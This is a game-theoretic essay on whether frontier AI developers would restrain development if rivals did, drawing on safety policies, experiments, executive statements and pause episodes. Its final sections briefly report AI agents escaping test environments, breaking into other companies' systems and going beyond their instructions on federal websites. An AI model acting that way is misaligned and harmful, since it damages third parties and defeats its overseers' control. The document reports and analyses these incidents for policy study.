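Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written similar provisions. Under its policy in force through 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The February 2026 version went further and made some delays depend on whether Anthropic still had a significant lead. A company that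 will wait only while it is ahead ranks P above S once a rival has caught up. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones, since those measures do little for society unless most of the field uses them.

Taken literally, these provisions fit a stag hunter's reasoning, because they justify lower safeguards by a rival's conduct. But they are weak evidence of a stag hunt. A company with prisoner's dilemma preferences would also welcome such a clause, as an excuse to race once a rival has behaved badly. The two would act differently while rivals were careful, when a stag hunter would maintain its safeguards and a prisoner's dilemma player would look for ways to cut them.

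### A race in the laboratory

Experimenters can fix the payoffs in advance, which nobody can do for real companies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants raced in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

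The more rounds a winner had played unsafe, the higher their risk of losing everything, including the prize. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind faced no such risk and kept what they had earned.

A single round has the deadlock payoffs given earlier, and only the accumulated risk makes the game a social dilemma. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, both players do better if they always play safe than if they always play unsafe. The table uses their formulas for players who make the same choice throughout the race. It also includes a 30% risk, which they did not test, and the share of unsafe choices that participants made from the second round onwards.

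| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Not tested |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

Therefore, none of the three groups was playing a prisoner's dilemma over the whole race. Participants' behavior also differed much less between the games than the payoffs would suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its members played unsafely somewhat more often. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they played.

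In the main analysis, which was exploratory, the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe was the opponent's choice in the previous round. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after both had chosen safe would have had about a 65% chance if the opponent had chosen unsafe instead. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned a different model in advance, which allows some pairs to be generally more aggressive than others. In that model, the chance rises only from 50% to 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

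Matching an opponent's unsafe play makes sense in all three groups. In the 10% group, unsafe play gains a player 50.4 compared with safe play if the opponent is safe and 55.8 if the opponent is unsafe. In the 60% group, it loses 10.4 if the opponent is safe and gains 21.8 if the opponent is unsafe. Unsafe play is more advantageous against an unsafe opponent in both groups, but the 10% game is a deadlock and the 60% game is a stag hunt. An observer who knew only that players tended to copy each other could not tell which group they were in.

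The paper's title puts falling behind first, but the evidence that it leads to unsafe play is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of unsafe play to about 57%. The result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe themselves, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to do it again. Unsafe play also puts people ahead, so it is hard to tell whether someone's position influenced their choices or resulted from them.

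The group facing a 90% risk had another option that the table doesn't show. Against an opponent who always plays unsafe, always playing unsafe is worth 6.8 and always playing safe is worth 5.4. Playing safe once and unsafe from then on has an expected value of 16.6, because the player finishes half a step behind and avoids the risk that comes with winning. At a 60% risk, playing unsafe from the start is worth 27.2, which is better than losing on purpose. A high enough risk can therefore make second place attractive, but only because the setback in this experiment, unlike an AI catastrophe, affects the winner alone.

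The August 2026 study *Humans Are More Diverse* tested language models in the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every low-risk decision and almost no high-risk ones, as a player might after calculating the payoffs for the whole race and trusting the opponent. The models differed in how they responded to their opponents and to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano did so at similar rates in both positions (84% and 87%).

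These models are not stand-ins for the companies that built them. Telling a model to take the role of a risk-loving executive raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The results are more useful for showing how inferring payoffs from conduct can go wrong. All these players faced the same payoffs, but an observer who worked backwards from how they played would have concluded that they were playing several different games.

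### Pausing from behind

A developer that will lose the race to superintelligence whatever it does has a reason to drop out if the leader might take more care with nobody close behind. The trailing developer loses either way, but pausing might lower the risk of catastrophe. It should therefore "pause from behind", even if it thinks that the risk is small and that the leader will probably not slow down. This is the argument for ranking S above P.

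The argument needs four conditions:

- The trailing developer cannot catch up at current speeds.
- The leader would not slow down by itself for long enough to lose first place.
- The trailing developer would rather live in a world that the leader controls than suffer a catastrophe.
- The first company past some threshold gains control, so there is no second prize worth racing for.

The leader may then have reason to slow down too. Pausing would delay its victory but not forfeit it, provided the leader can see that the other developer has paused, is sure it could restart in time to stay ahead, and is confident that no new method will let the other developer overtake it in the meantime. Both companies would then hold back for as long as these conditions lasted, even though neither had promised anything.

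With less than complete certainty, the trailing developer faces a trade-off. Let w be its chance of winning if it races on, and r the average reduction in risk if it withdraws. Using the earlier symbols for the prize (W), the loser's payoff (L), the catastrophe (D) and its probability in a race (p), withdrawing is better if

r(L − D) > w(1 − p)(W − L).

Suppose W is 10, L is −2, D is −100 and p is 15%. If the leader has an even chance of using the extra time, and using it would cut the risk by 4 percentage points, then r is 2 points. The trailing developer should then withdraw if its chance of winning is below about 19%. In an even race, it should withdraw only if r is more than 5 points.

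A prize for second place can reverse this result. If revenue from staying in the race made a safe second place worth 1 instead of −2, racing would be worth −14.15 even with no chance of winning, compared with −14.74 for withdrawing. This is probably the largest obstacle for AI companies, since several of them can sell models at the same time and one in second or third place can still earn billions. The first condition is doubtful as well. OpenAI seemed far ahead at the end of 2022, Google alarmed it three years later, and by late 2026 many observers thought Anthropic was leading. After seeing the order change so often, a company has little reason to think its own position hopeless.

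The race also involves more than two companies. If the third-placed developer withdraws, the leader still has to worry about the second, so r may be close to zero unless several developers withdraw together. A trailing developer may also distrust the leader too much to accept the third condition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Someone who believes that has a reason to stay in the race even if they don't expect to win.

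The argument could even make a race more dangerous. A leader that wants its rivals to give up has a reason to race harder, to show them they cannot catch it. Drivers in a game of chicken use the same strategy when they try to convince each other that they will never swerve. If a rival misjudges its chances and stays in, both companies will have taken extra risks for nothing.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to pausing while behind. It would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. That ranks S above P, but only when OpenAI judges that the leader meets those conditions. In their November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

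To count as pausing from behind, a trailing company would have to stop while it still had the money to continue, and let the leader verify that it had stopped. The clearest departures from the frontier had other causes. Inflection AI, which had raised more than $1 billion to build its own models, lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Character.AI moved away from training its own large models after Google rehired its founders that August. Both companies faced heavy costs, and many of their researchers continued the same work for a larger competitor, so their departures probably did little to relieve the pressure on the leader. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model doesn't count either, because Amodei attributed it to security and alignment, and Anthropic was not obviously behind.

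## Whether developers say they would stop if rivals stopped

A developer that pauses while its rivals race shows how it ranks S and P. To learn how it ranks R and T, we need to know what it would do if its rivals had stopped. Frontier companies have almost never been in that position, so most of the evidence is what their leaders say they would do.

### Asking about every case in advance

Economists have a laboratory method for studying this question that gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr used it in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each contributed token paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4.

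Each student first chose a contribution. They then filled in a table of what they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 20. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the experimenters took the contribution from the table. The other three gave the amount they had first chosen. Any student's table could affect what the group earned, so students had a reason to fill it in honestly.

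In terms of money, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If all four students give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a student who keeps everything while the other three give everything gets 44. If nobody gives, each has 20. A student who gives everything while the others give nothing gets 8. Yet half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less.

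In the bottom row of the table, the others give all 20 tokens, and the student knows this. The student faces no penalty and chooses between keeping everything for 44 tokens (T) and giving everything for 32 (R). Anyone who gives everything in that row ranks R above T, so they must care about something besides tokens.

A company's promise to stop if its rivals stop is like an entry in that bottom row, except that no experimenter will carry it out. The shares of each type do not transfer to AI companies, because the students played once, for small sums, and were accountable to nobody. But the experiment's standard for a good answer still applies. A developer would meet it by saying what it would do if only some of its rivals stopped, as well as if all of them did, and by having a reason to think its answer might count.

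### Why a promise shows less than a choice

Suppose a developer with prisoner's dilemma preferences could sign a contract to restrain if and only if its rival does. The rival could no longer get T, the payoff for advancing alone, because the developer would advance too. The rival would have to choose between R (both restrain), worth 3, and P (both advance), worth 2, so it would restrain. The contract would raise both payoffs from 2 to 3, so the developer should be eager to sign it. Signing would show that the developer prefers R to P, but not whether it prefers R to T, because the contract removes the option of advancing alone.

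A promise without a contract is even easier for such a developer to make. If the rival believes the promise and stops, the developer can continue anyway and get a payoff of 4.

| Developer's preferences | Would sign a binding pledge to match its rival | Would make a promise it could break | Would keep that promise once the rival had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Only if it feared retaliation |
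| Stag hunt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | Only if it could not make the rival give way | Yes | Only if it feared retaliation |
| Deadlock | Only if it was sure the rival would race | Yes | No |

Only the last column distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Even there, a developer that would otherwise cheat can keep its word because it fears rivals will start again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The clearest evidence would be a developer that kept its word when nobody could have caught it cheating, but outsiders cannot observe that case.

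A developer that promises to stop if its rivals stop also gives up nothing if that condition is never met. It can gain more in goodwill than it loses by taking on a small risk of having to deliver, like a politician who backs a bill that is unlikely to pass. If the condition is that five rivals all stop, and each has an independent 50% chance of stopping, the chance that the developer would have to keep its promise is about 3%.

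The promise "We will stop if everyone else does" is hard to interpret because its condition is so broad. A company that never intends to stop can make it with little risk of being held to it. A sincere company would also make it in Sen's assurance problem, where a player prefers to cooperate only when all the others do.

### What the companies have promised

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, where the company said it would step aside and help a careful rival that was close to building AGI. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

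The clause in OpenAI's charter is more precise than most later statements, but it has had no visible effect. By autumn 2026, many observers thought that Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-focused lab, was in the lead, and OpenAI was still competing with it. This does not breach the charter, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to winning. The clause also deals with a rival that is about to win, whereas the question here is what OpenAI would do if its rivals stopped.

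Demis Hassabis has come closer to answering the question. In September 2025, protesters on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office asked him to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other major developers did. In an interview at Davos the following January, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause. He said, "I think so." Taken at face value, that means he ranks R above T. But he was speaking for himself about what he would advocate, and he does not control the board or shareholders of Google DeepMind's parent company. His answer also assumed that every other company and country would pause, which is an extremely demanding condition.

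The fullest statement from a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026. Most of it is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if outsiders could verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

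The statement has two conditions. Somebody must first build the verification systems, and the other leading developers must then slow down in a way those systems can confirm. There is no mention of penalties. A company that needs only proof of its rivals' restraint has stag hunt preferences, so taken literally, the statement is the clearest claim by any frontier company that it prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing while its rivals hold back (T).

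One reason to discount Anthropic's statement "We expect that we would" is that it is a forecast, which a company can get wrong without breaking its word. Favaro and Clark also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they specified none of these for Anthropic. They described the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous", because a developer that continued while the others paused could inherit the lead. This implies a large T, the payoff from continuing while others pause. They may have had other companies in mind, but they gave no reason why Anthropic would not be tempted too.

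The condition might also never be met. Favaro and Clark compared the task to nuclear arms control and noted that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, longer than they thought the world has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. A promise that a company will probably never have to keep lets it look responsible to investors at little risk, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days before the proposal, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

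However, Anthropic also said it would do research and "take actions" to help build the verification systems. A company that was counting on its condition never being met would have no reason to spend money on meeting it. So a good test of the June statement is how much Anthropic spends on these systems, which would help others hold it to that statement.

OpenAI took a different line in a report published the day before Anthropic's. It said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. A few days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in a post an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. The same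 post listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

Neither document says what OpenAI would do if its rivals stopped and no government made it follow. Leaving the decision to governments makes sense for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would be tempted to cheat without an outside authority. It makes just as much sense for a company in a stag hunt that doubts its rivals will stop, or for a company that expects governments to do nothing.

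### Amodei's essay and the replies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that joint restraint had become more valuable than it used to be, which in the terms of the game means that R had risen. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He wrote that current models, by contrast, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

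Amodei's plan had three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei made no such commitment on the other two, which he said would need coordination across the industry and between governments.

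Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down. Anthropic's only unconditional promise was to let outside evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Those evaluators could also verify a limit on the pace of development, but Anthropic had not committed to one.

In September, Amodei asked less of other developers than Anthropic had in June, and he offered less in return. Anthropic's June condition covered developers in several countries, while Amodei was willing to begin with the democracies. In June the company expected that it might pause, but in September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and by November he was calling a pause undesirable. Anthropic had forecast slowing or pausing as alternatives, so it could still keep to that forecast by slowing down, but its chief executive seems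 unlikely to choose a pause.

Amodei made another promise in his November essay, in a parenthesis. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This promise does not depend on what rivals do, so it implies that Anthropic would rank S above P if it stopped believing this. But the company would have to change its own mind, and people whose careers and fortunes depend on building AI may be slow to conclude that nobody can do it safely.

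Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies to the September essay came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Altman agreed ninety minutes later that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said that evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed work.

Of the three, only Altman promised to do anything. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI followed through in November, announcing agreements with four outside groups. This was conditional cooperation of a sort, since OpenAI matched a step Anthropic had already taken. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, and people who match small contributions may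 not match large ones.

Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He described writing safety cases, which are documents arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough, before training runs that OpenAI expects to increase capability significantly. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, presents this as a decision to start slowing down, but safety cases would not necessarily slow development. A safety case could delay a training run if the evidence fell short, but it might cause no delay if staff finished it while the computers were being set up.

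| Who and when | What they promised | Condition | Did they say what they would do if all rivals stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | To stop competing and help | A like-minded, careful rival is close to AGI | No |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Nothing on Google's behalf | Every company and country pauses | Yes, he thought he would advocate a pause |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing firm | Rivals verifiably slow down | Yes, it expected to slow down or pause |
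| OpenAI, June 2026 | Nothing | None stated | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators | None | No |
| Altman, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators and safety cases | None | No |
| Musk, September 2026 | Nothing | None stated | No |
| Hassabis, September 2026 | Nothing | None stated | No |

No developer has yet made a firm commitment to stop if rivals stop. Most of the firm commitments in the table are about being open with outsiders or checking for danger, while most of the statements about stopping are forecasts and opinions.

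### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

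None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company in a deadlock could sign such an accord without giving up anything it wanted, so the signatures provide no evidence about R and T.

The accord might still matter later, because a slowdown would need people inside each company who could confirm it. Amodei counts the accord as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. But an auditor who reports only to a company's board does not reassure its rivals. To reassure them, the auditor would have to measure the pace of development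 and tell them the result.

### What would make a promise informative

The political scientist Andrew Kydd bases his theory of trust in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) on whether a state prefers R to T. He treats a state as trustworthy if it does, meaning it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. To trust a state is to think it probably has that preference. A state can earn trust by making a gesture that a trustworthy state would be willing to make and an untrustworthy one would not.

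A gesture of restraint can signal that a state is trustworthy, even though an untrustworthy state gains more from being trusted. The untrustworthy state also gives up more by making the gesture, because it must pass up a chance to exploit the other side now in order to have a chance later.

For example, with the payoffs used at the start, suppose two developers meet twice and a share w of the stakes depends on the first meeting. The rival has an even chance of restraining the first time, and restrains the second time only if the developer restrained the first time. A developer with prisoner's dilemma preferences could restrain at first to win the rival's trust, then advance the second time. This gains it 2 − 3w over advancing both times. A stag hunter that restrains both times gains 2 − 2w over the same baseline.

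| Share of the stakes in the first meeting | Gain for a prisoner's dilemma player that restrains, then cheats | Gain for a stag hunter that restrains twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | −0.4 | 0.4 |

A rival learns nothing from a small gesture, because both kinds of developer would make it. Only the stag hunter would make a gesture that put 80% of the stakes at risk. But that gesture would be too large if the rival's initial chance of restraint were 20% instead of 50%. The stag hunter would then lose 0.08 by making it, so neither kind of developer would make the first move.

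Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War and argues that Mikhail Gorbachev's later concessions were large enough to earn the West's trust. They included the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Favaro and Clark cite the same treaty as proof that verification is possible. The precedent is more demanding than they suggest, because one side earned trust by giving up more than the other.

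By this standard, posts on social media are almost no evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which would be the right kind of evidence if outsiders could check the amounts. In an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a listing can be expensive, but a company can have other reasons to delay and can train models just as fast while private. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same test to Amodei, who was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

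A company could make its promise more informative without stopping first, for example by specifying what would trigger it. Anthropic's condition refers to "developers at or near the frontier", which leaves it free to say that some company it had not mentioned was still racing. If Anthropic named the companies, the length of the slowdown and the people who would judge whether the condition had been met, everyone could tell when it had to keep its promise.

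Outside checks would have to cover the whole company. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra models into more secure environments after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. The computing power it gave those models fell by 59% in a week, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. An inspector who looked only at Astra would have reported a sharp slowdown, even though the company was using nearly as much computing power as before.

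Whether a developer keeps its promise to stop also depends on the penalty for breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a developer gains 1 by cheating, so a penalty of just over 1 deters it if detection is certain. If inspectors would catch only half of all cheating, the penalty has to be more than 2, and if they would catch a tenth, more than 10. Better inspection therefore reduces the penalty a company has to accept. Embedded evaluators can publish their findings, but they cannot fine anyone.

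Penalties make a company's preferences harder to infer. A company that agrees to pay a large fine if it breaks its promise is more likely to keep it, but when it does, we cannot tell whether it ranked R above T all along or was afraid of the fine. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a slowdown, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether inspection alone would be enough. A company that keeps its promise under inspection with no fine is better evidence for that.

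### Antitrust law and China

Companies that have not promised to stop usually give one of two reasons: American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, or Chinese developers might carry on.

Developers that publicly discuss slowing down together face a real legal risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs, who are seeking triple damages, rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

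A public promise to slow down if rivals do is therefore close to the most legally risky thing a chief executive can say on the subject. Hassabis and Altman may have avoided saying what they would do if everyone stopped because their lawyers told them to, so it is hard to infer their preferences from their silence. The legal risk also makes the promises that companies did make slightly more informative, since a company that wanted only goodwill could have found a safer way to get it.

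Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, but it does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, letting in inspectors or publishing how much computing power it uses. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But Amodei asked governments only to permit certain safety discussions among competitors, and a company that wanted cover for a cartel would probably have asked for more. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies that coordinated under an American waiver could still face trouble in Europe.

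Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI will therefore find it hard to blame antitrust law if it does not slow down.

China is the more serious obstacle, because a single holdout can undo restraint in an assurance problem. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can still slow down by as much as the American lead, but that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more.

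Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by nine months. If American companies went at half speed while Chinese ones kept up the old American pace, the lead would be gone in eighteen months, in which the American companies would have made nine months' progress. They would have been delayed by nine months, and slowing down more or less sharply would change how long the lead lasted but not the total delay. Nine months is less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, so his plan needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, because they would then slow down as well.

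Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If he is right, fear of China is a weak reason to refuse a modest slowdown, even without a treaty.

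One way to tell a sincere worry about China from an excuse is to see whether a company would join its American competitors in a slowdown of a few weeks. A company that believes it is months ahead of its Chinese rivals, and would stop if they did, should be willing to join. If it refuses and gives China as the reason, either it privately thinks its lead is much smaller than it says, or it would prefer to keep racing.

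## What developers did when a rival held back

Suppose a frontier developer stopped all work on more capable models for a year and let outside inspectors confirm it. Suppose also that its closest rival believed the inspectors' reports and had the money and computing power to carry on. If the rival stopped too, that would be strong evidence that it ranked R above T, while continuing at full speed would be strong evidence of the opposite ranking.

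In this hypothetical test, the pause has to cover training, not just release, and last long enough for a rival to change its plans and for outsiders to see the change. The rival has to hear about the pause early and expect it to continue. The company's reason for stopping should also be one that its rival does not share.

No developer has run this test, but several have held something back while their rivals were watching.

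| Date | What stopped | For how long | When rivals could know | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nothing, though a letter asked for a pause in training | Six months requested | At once | Developers kept training and Musk launched xAI |
| April 2026 | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Open-ended | At once | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra five months later |
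| July 2026 | Some of OpenAI's training | Weeks | By the end of July | Anthropic paused some training after incidents of its own |
| 25 September 2026 | Training of OpenAI's latest models | No end date given | At once | No rival announced a matching pause |
| 28 September 2026 | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but a successor came out in November | At once | Chinese rivals released models in October and November |
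| November 2026 | The main training run for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | 30 November | Too early to tell |

### The 2023 letter and xAI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. No leading developer agreed, so no rival had to decide how to respond to a pause.

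Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering a company called X.AI in Nevada, and he announced xAI in July, before the six months were up. Asking others to stop while preparing to advance is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would behave. But nobody had stopped, so Musk was choosing between joining a race (P) and staying out of it (S). He could also have obeyed the letter and still built his company, because the first model xAI announced, that November, was weaker than GPT-4. A freeze at the frontier would have given xAI time to catch up.

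OpenAI came closer to a real pause that spring. In April, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. If Altman's remark counts as a pause, Google advanced while OpenAI, the leader, held back. But Altman was not offering to hold back if others did, and OpenAI was still building new things on top of GPT-4. Google was trying to catch up with a model already on sale.

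For most of the following year, nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4. Someone who looked only at releases might have thought the labs had complied with the letter.

### Two Anthropic models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It restricted the preview version to selected organisations. Rivals knew about the restriction immediately, and Anthropic presumably gave up sales by limiting access.

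However, Anthropic did not stop developing AI or using it to speed up its own work. On 4 June, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios. A developer that withholds a powerful model from customers but uses it for research may lose revenue without falling behind its rivals.

OpenAI went on to develop similar abilities. In August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming Astra model might meet OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability, and it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic's restraint therefore did not keep such a model off the market for long. But the launch doesn't show how OpenAI ranks T and R, because Anthropic had not asked anyone to stop building models like Mythos, and OpenAI might have thought that its safeguards made release acceptable.

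The restriction on Anthropic's Fable model is harder to interpret. In June 2026, TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* called the model "now-banned" in passing, without explaining who had banned it, why, or for how long. The restriction did not end the Fable line, since in November Anthropic published an account of teams of AI agents running on Claude Fable 5.2.

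If a government imposed the restriction, it isn't evidence of what Anthropic prefers, but it could still be useful evidence about Anthropic's rivals, because an order against one company doesn't give the others the same reason to stop. OpenAI showed no sign of slowing down that month and named building an automated AI researcher as one of its main goals. But it would probably have had that goal without the restriction, and a ban on one finished model might not stop its developer from training another.

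### OpenAI stops training, twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. By the end of the month, Altman had said publicly that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler pointed out that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement to slow down.

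Anthropic also held back that summer, moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pausing non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. If Anthropic had done this because OpenAI had stopped, its decision would be the best evidence so far that a frontier developer ranks R above T.

But the newspaper describes these steps as a response to Anthropic's own incidents. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models reached systems outside the test. Meta also reported a loss of control, according to a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders. Each company therefore had its own reason to slow down, regardless of what the others did, much as drug companies may all invest in a field after the same scientific discovery.

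OpenAI's slowdown was also brief and partial. It moved most of the computing power it withdrew from Astra to its other models. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August post by Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman still meant to release Astra soon, and OpenAI did so within weeks.

OpenAI's pause, which began on 25 September, came closer to the ideal test. Less than two weeks earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI also paused evaluations and some internal use of the models, but kept ChatGPT and its paid service for developers running as normal.

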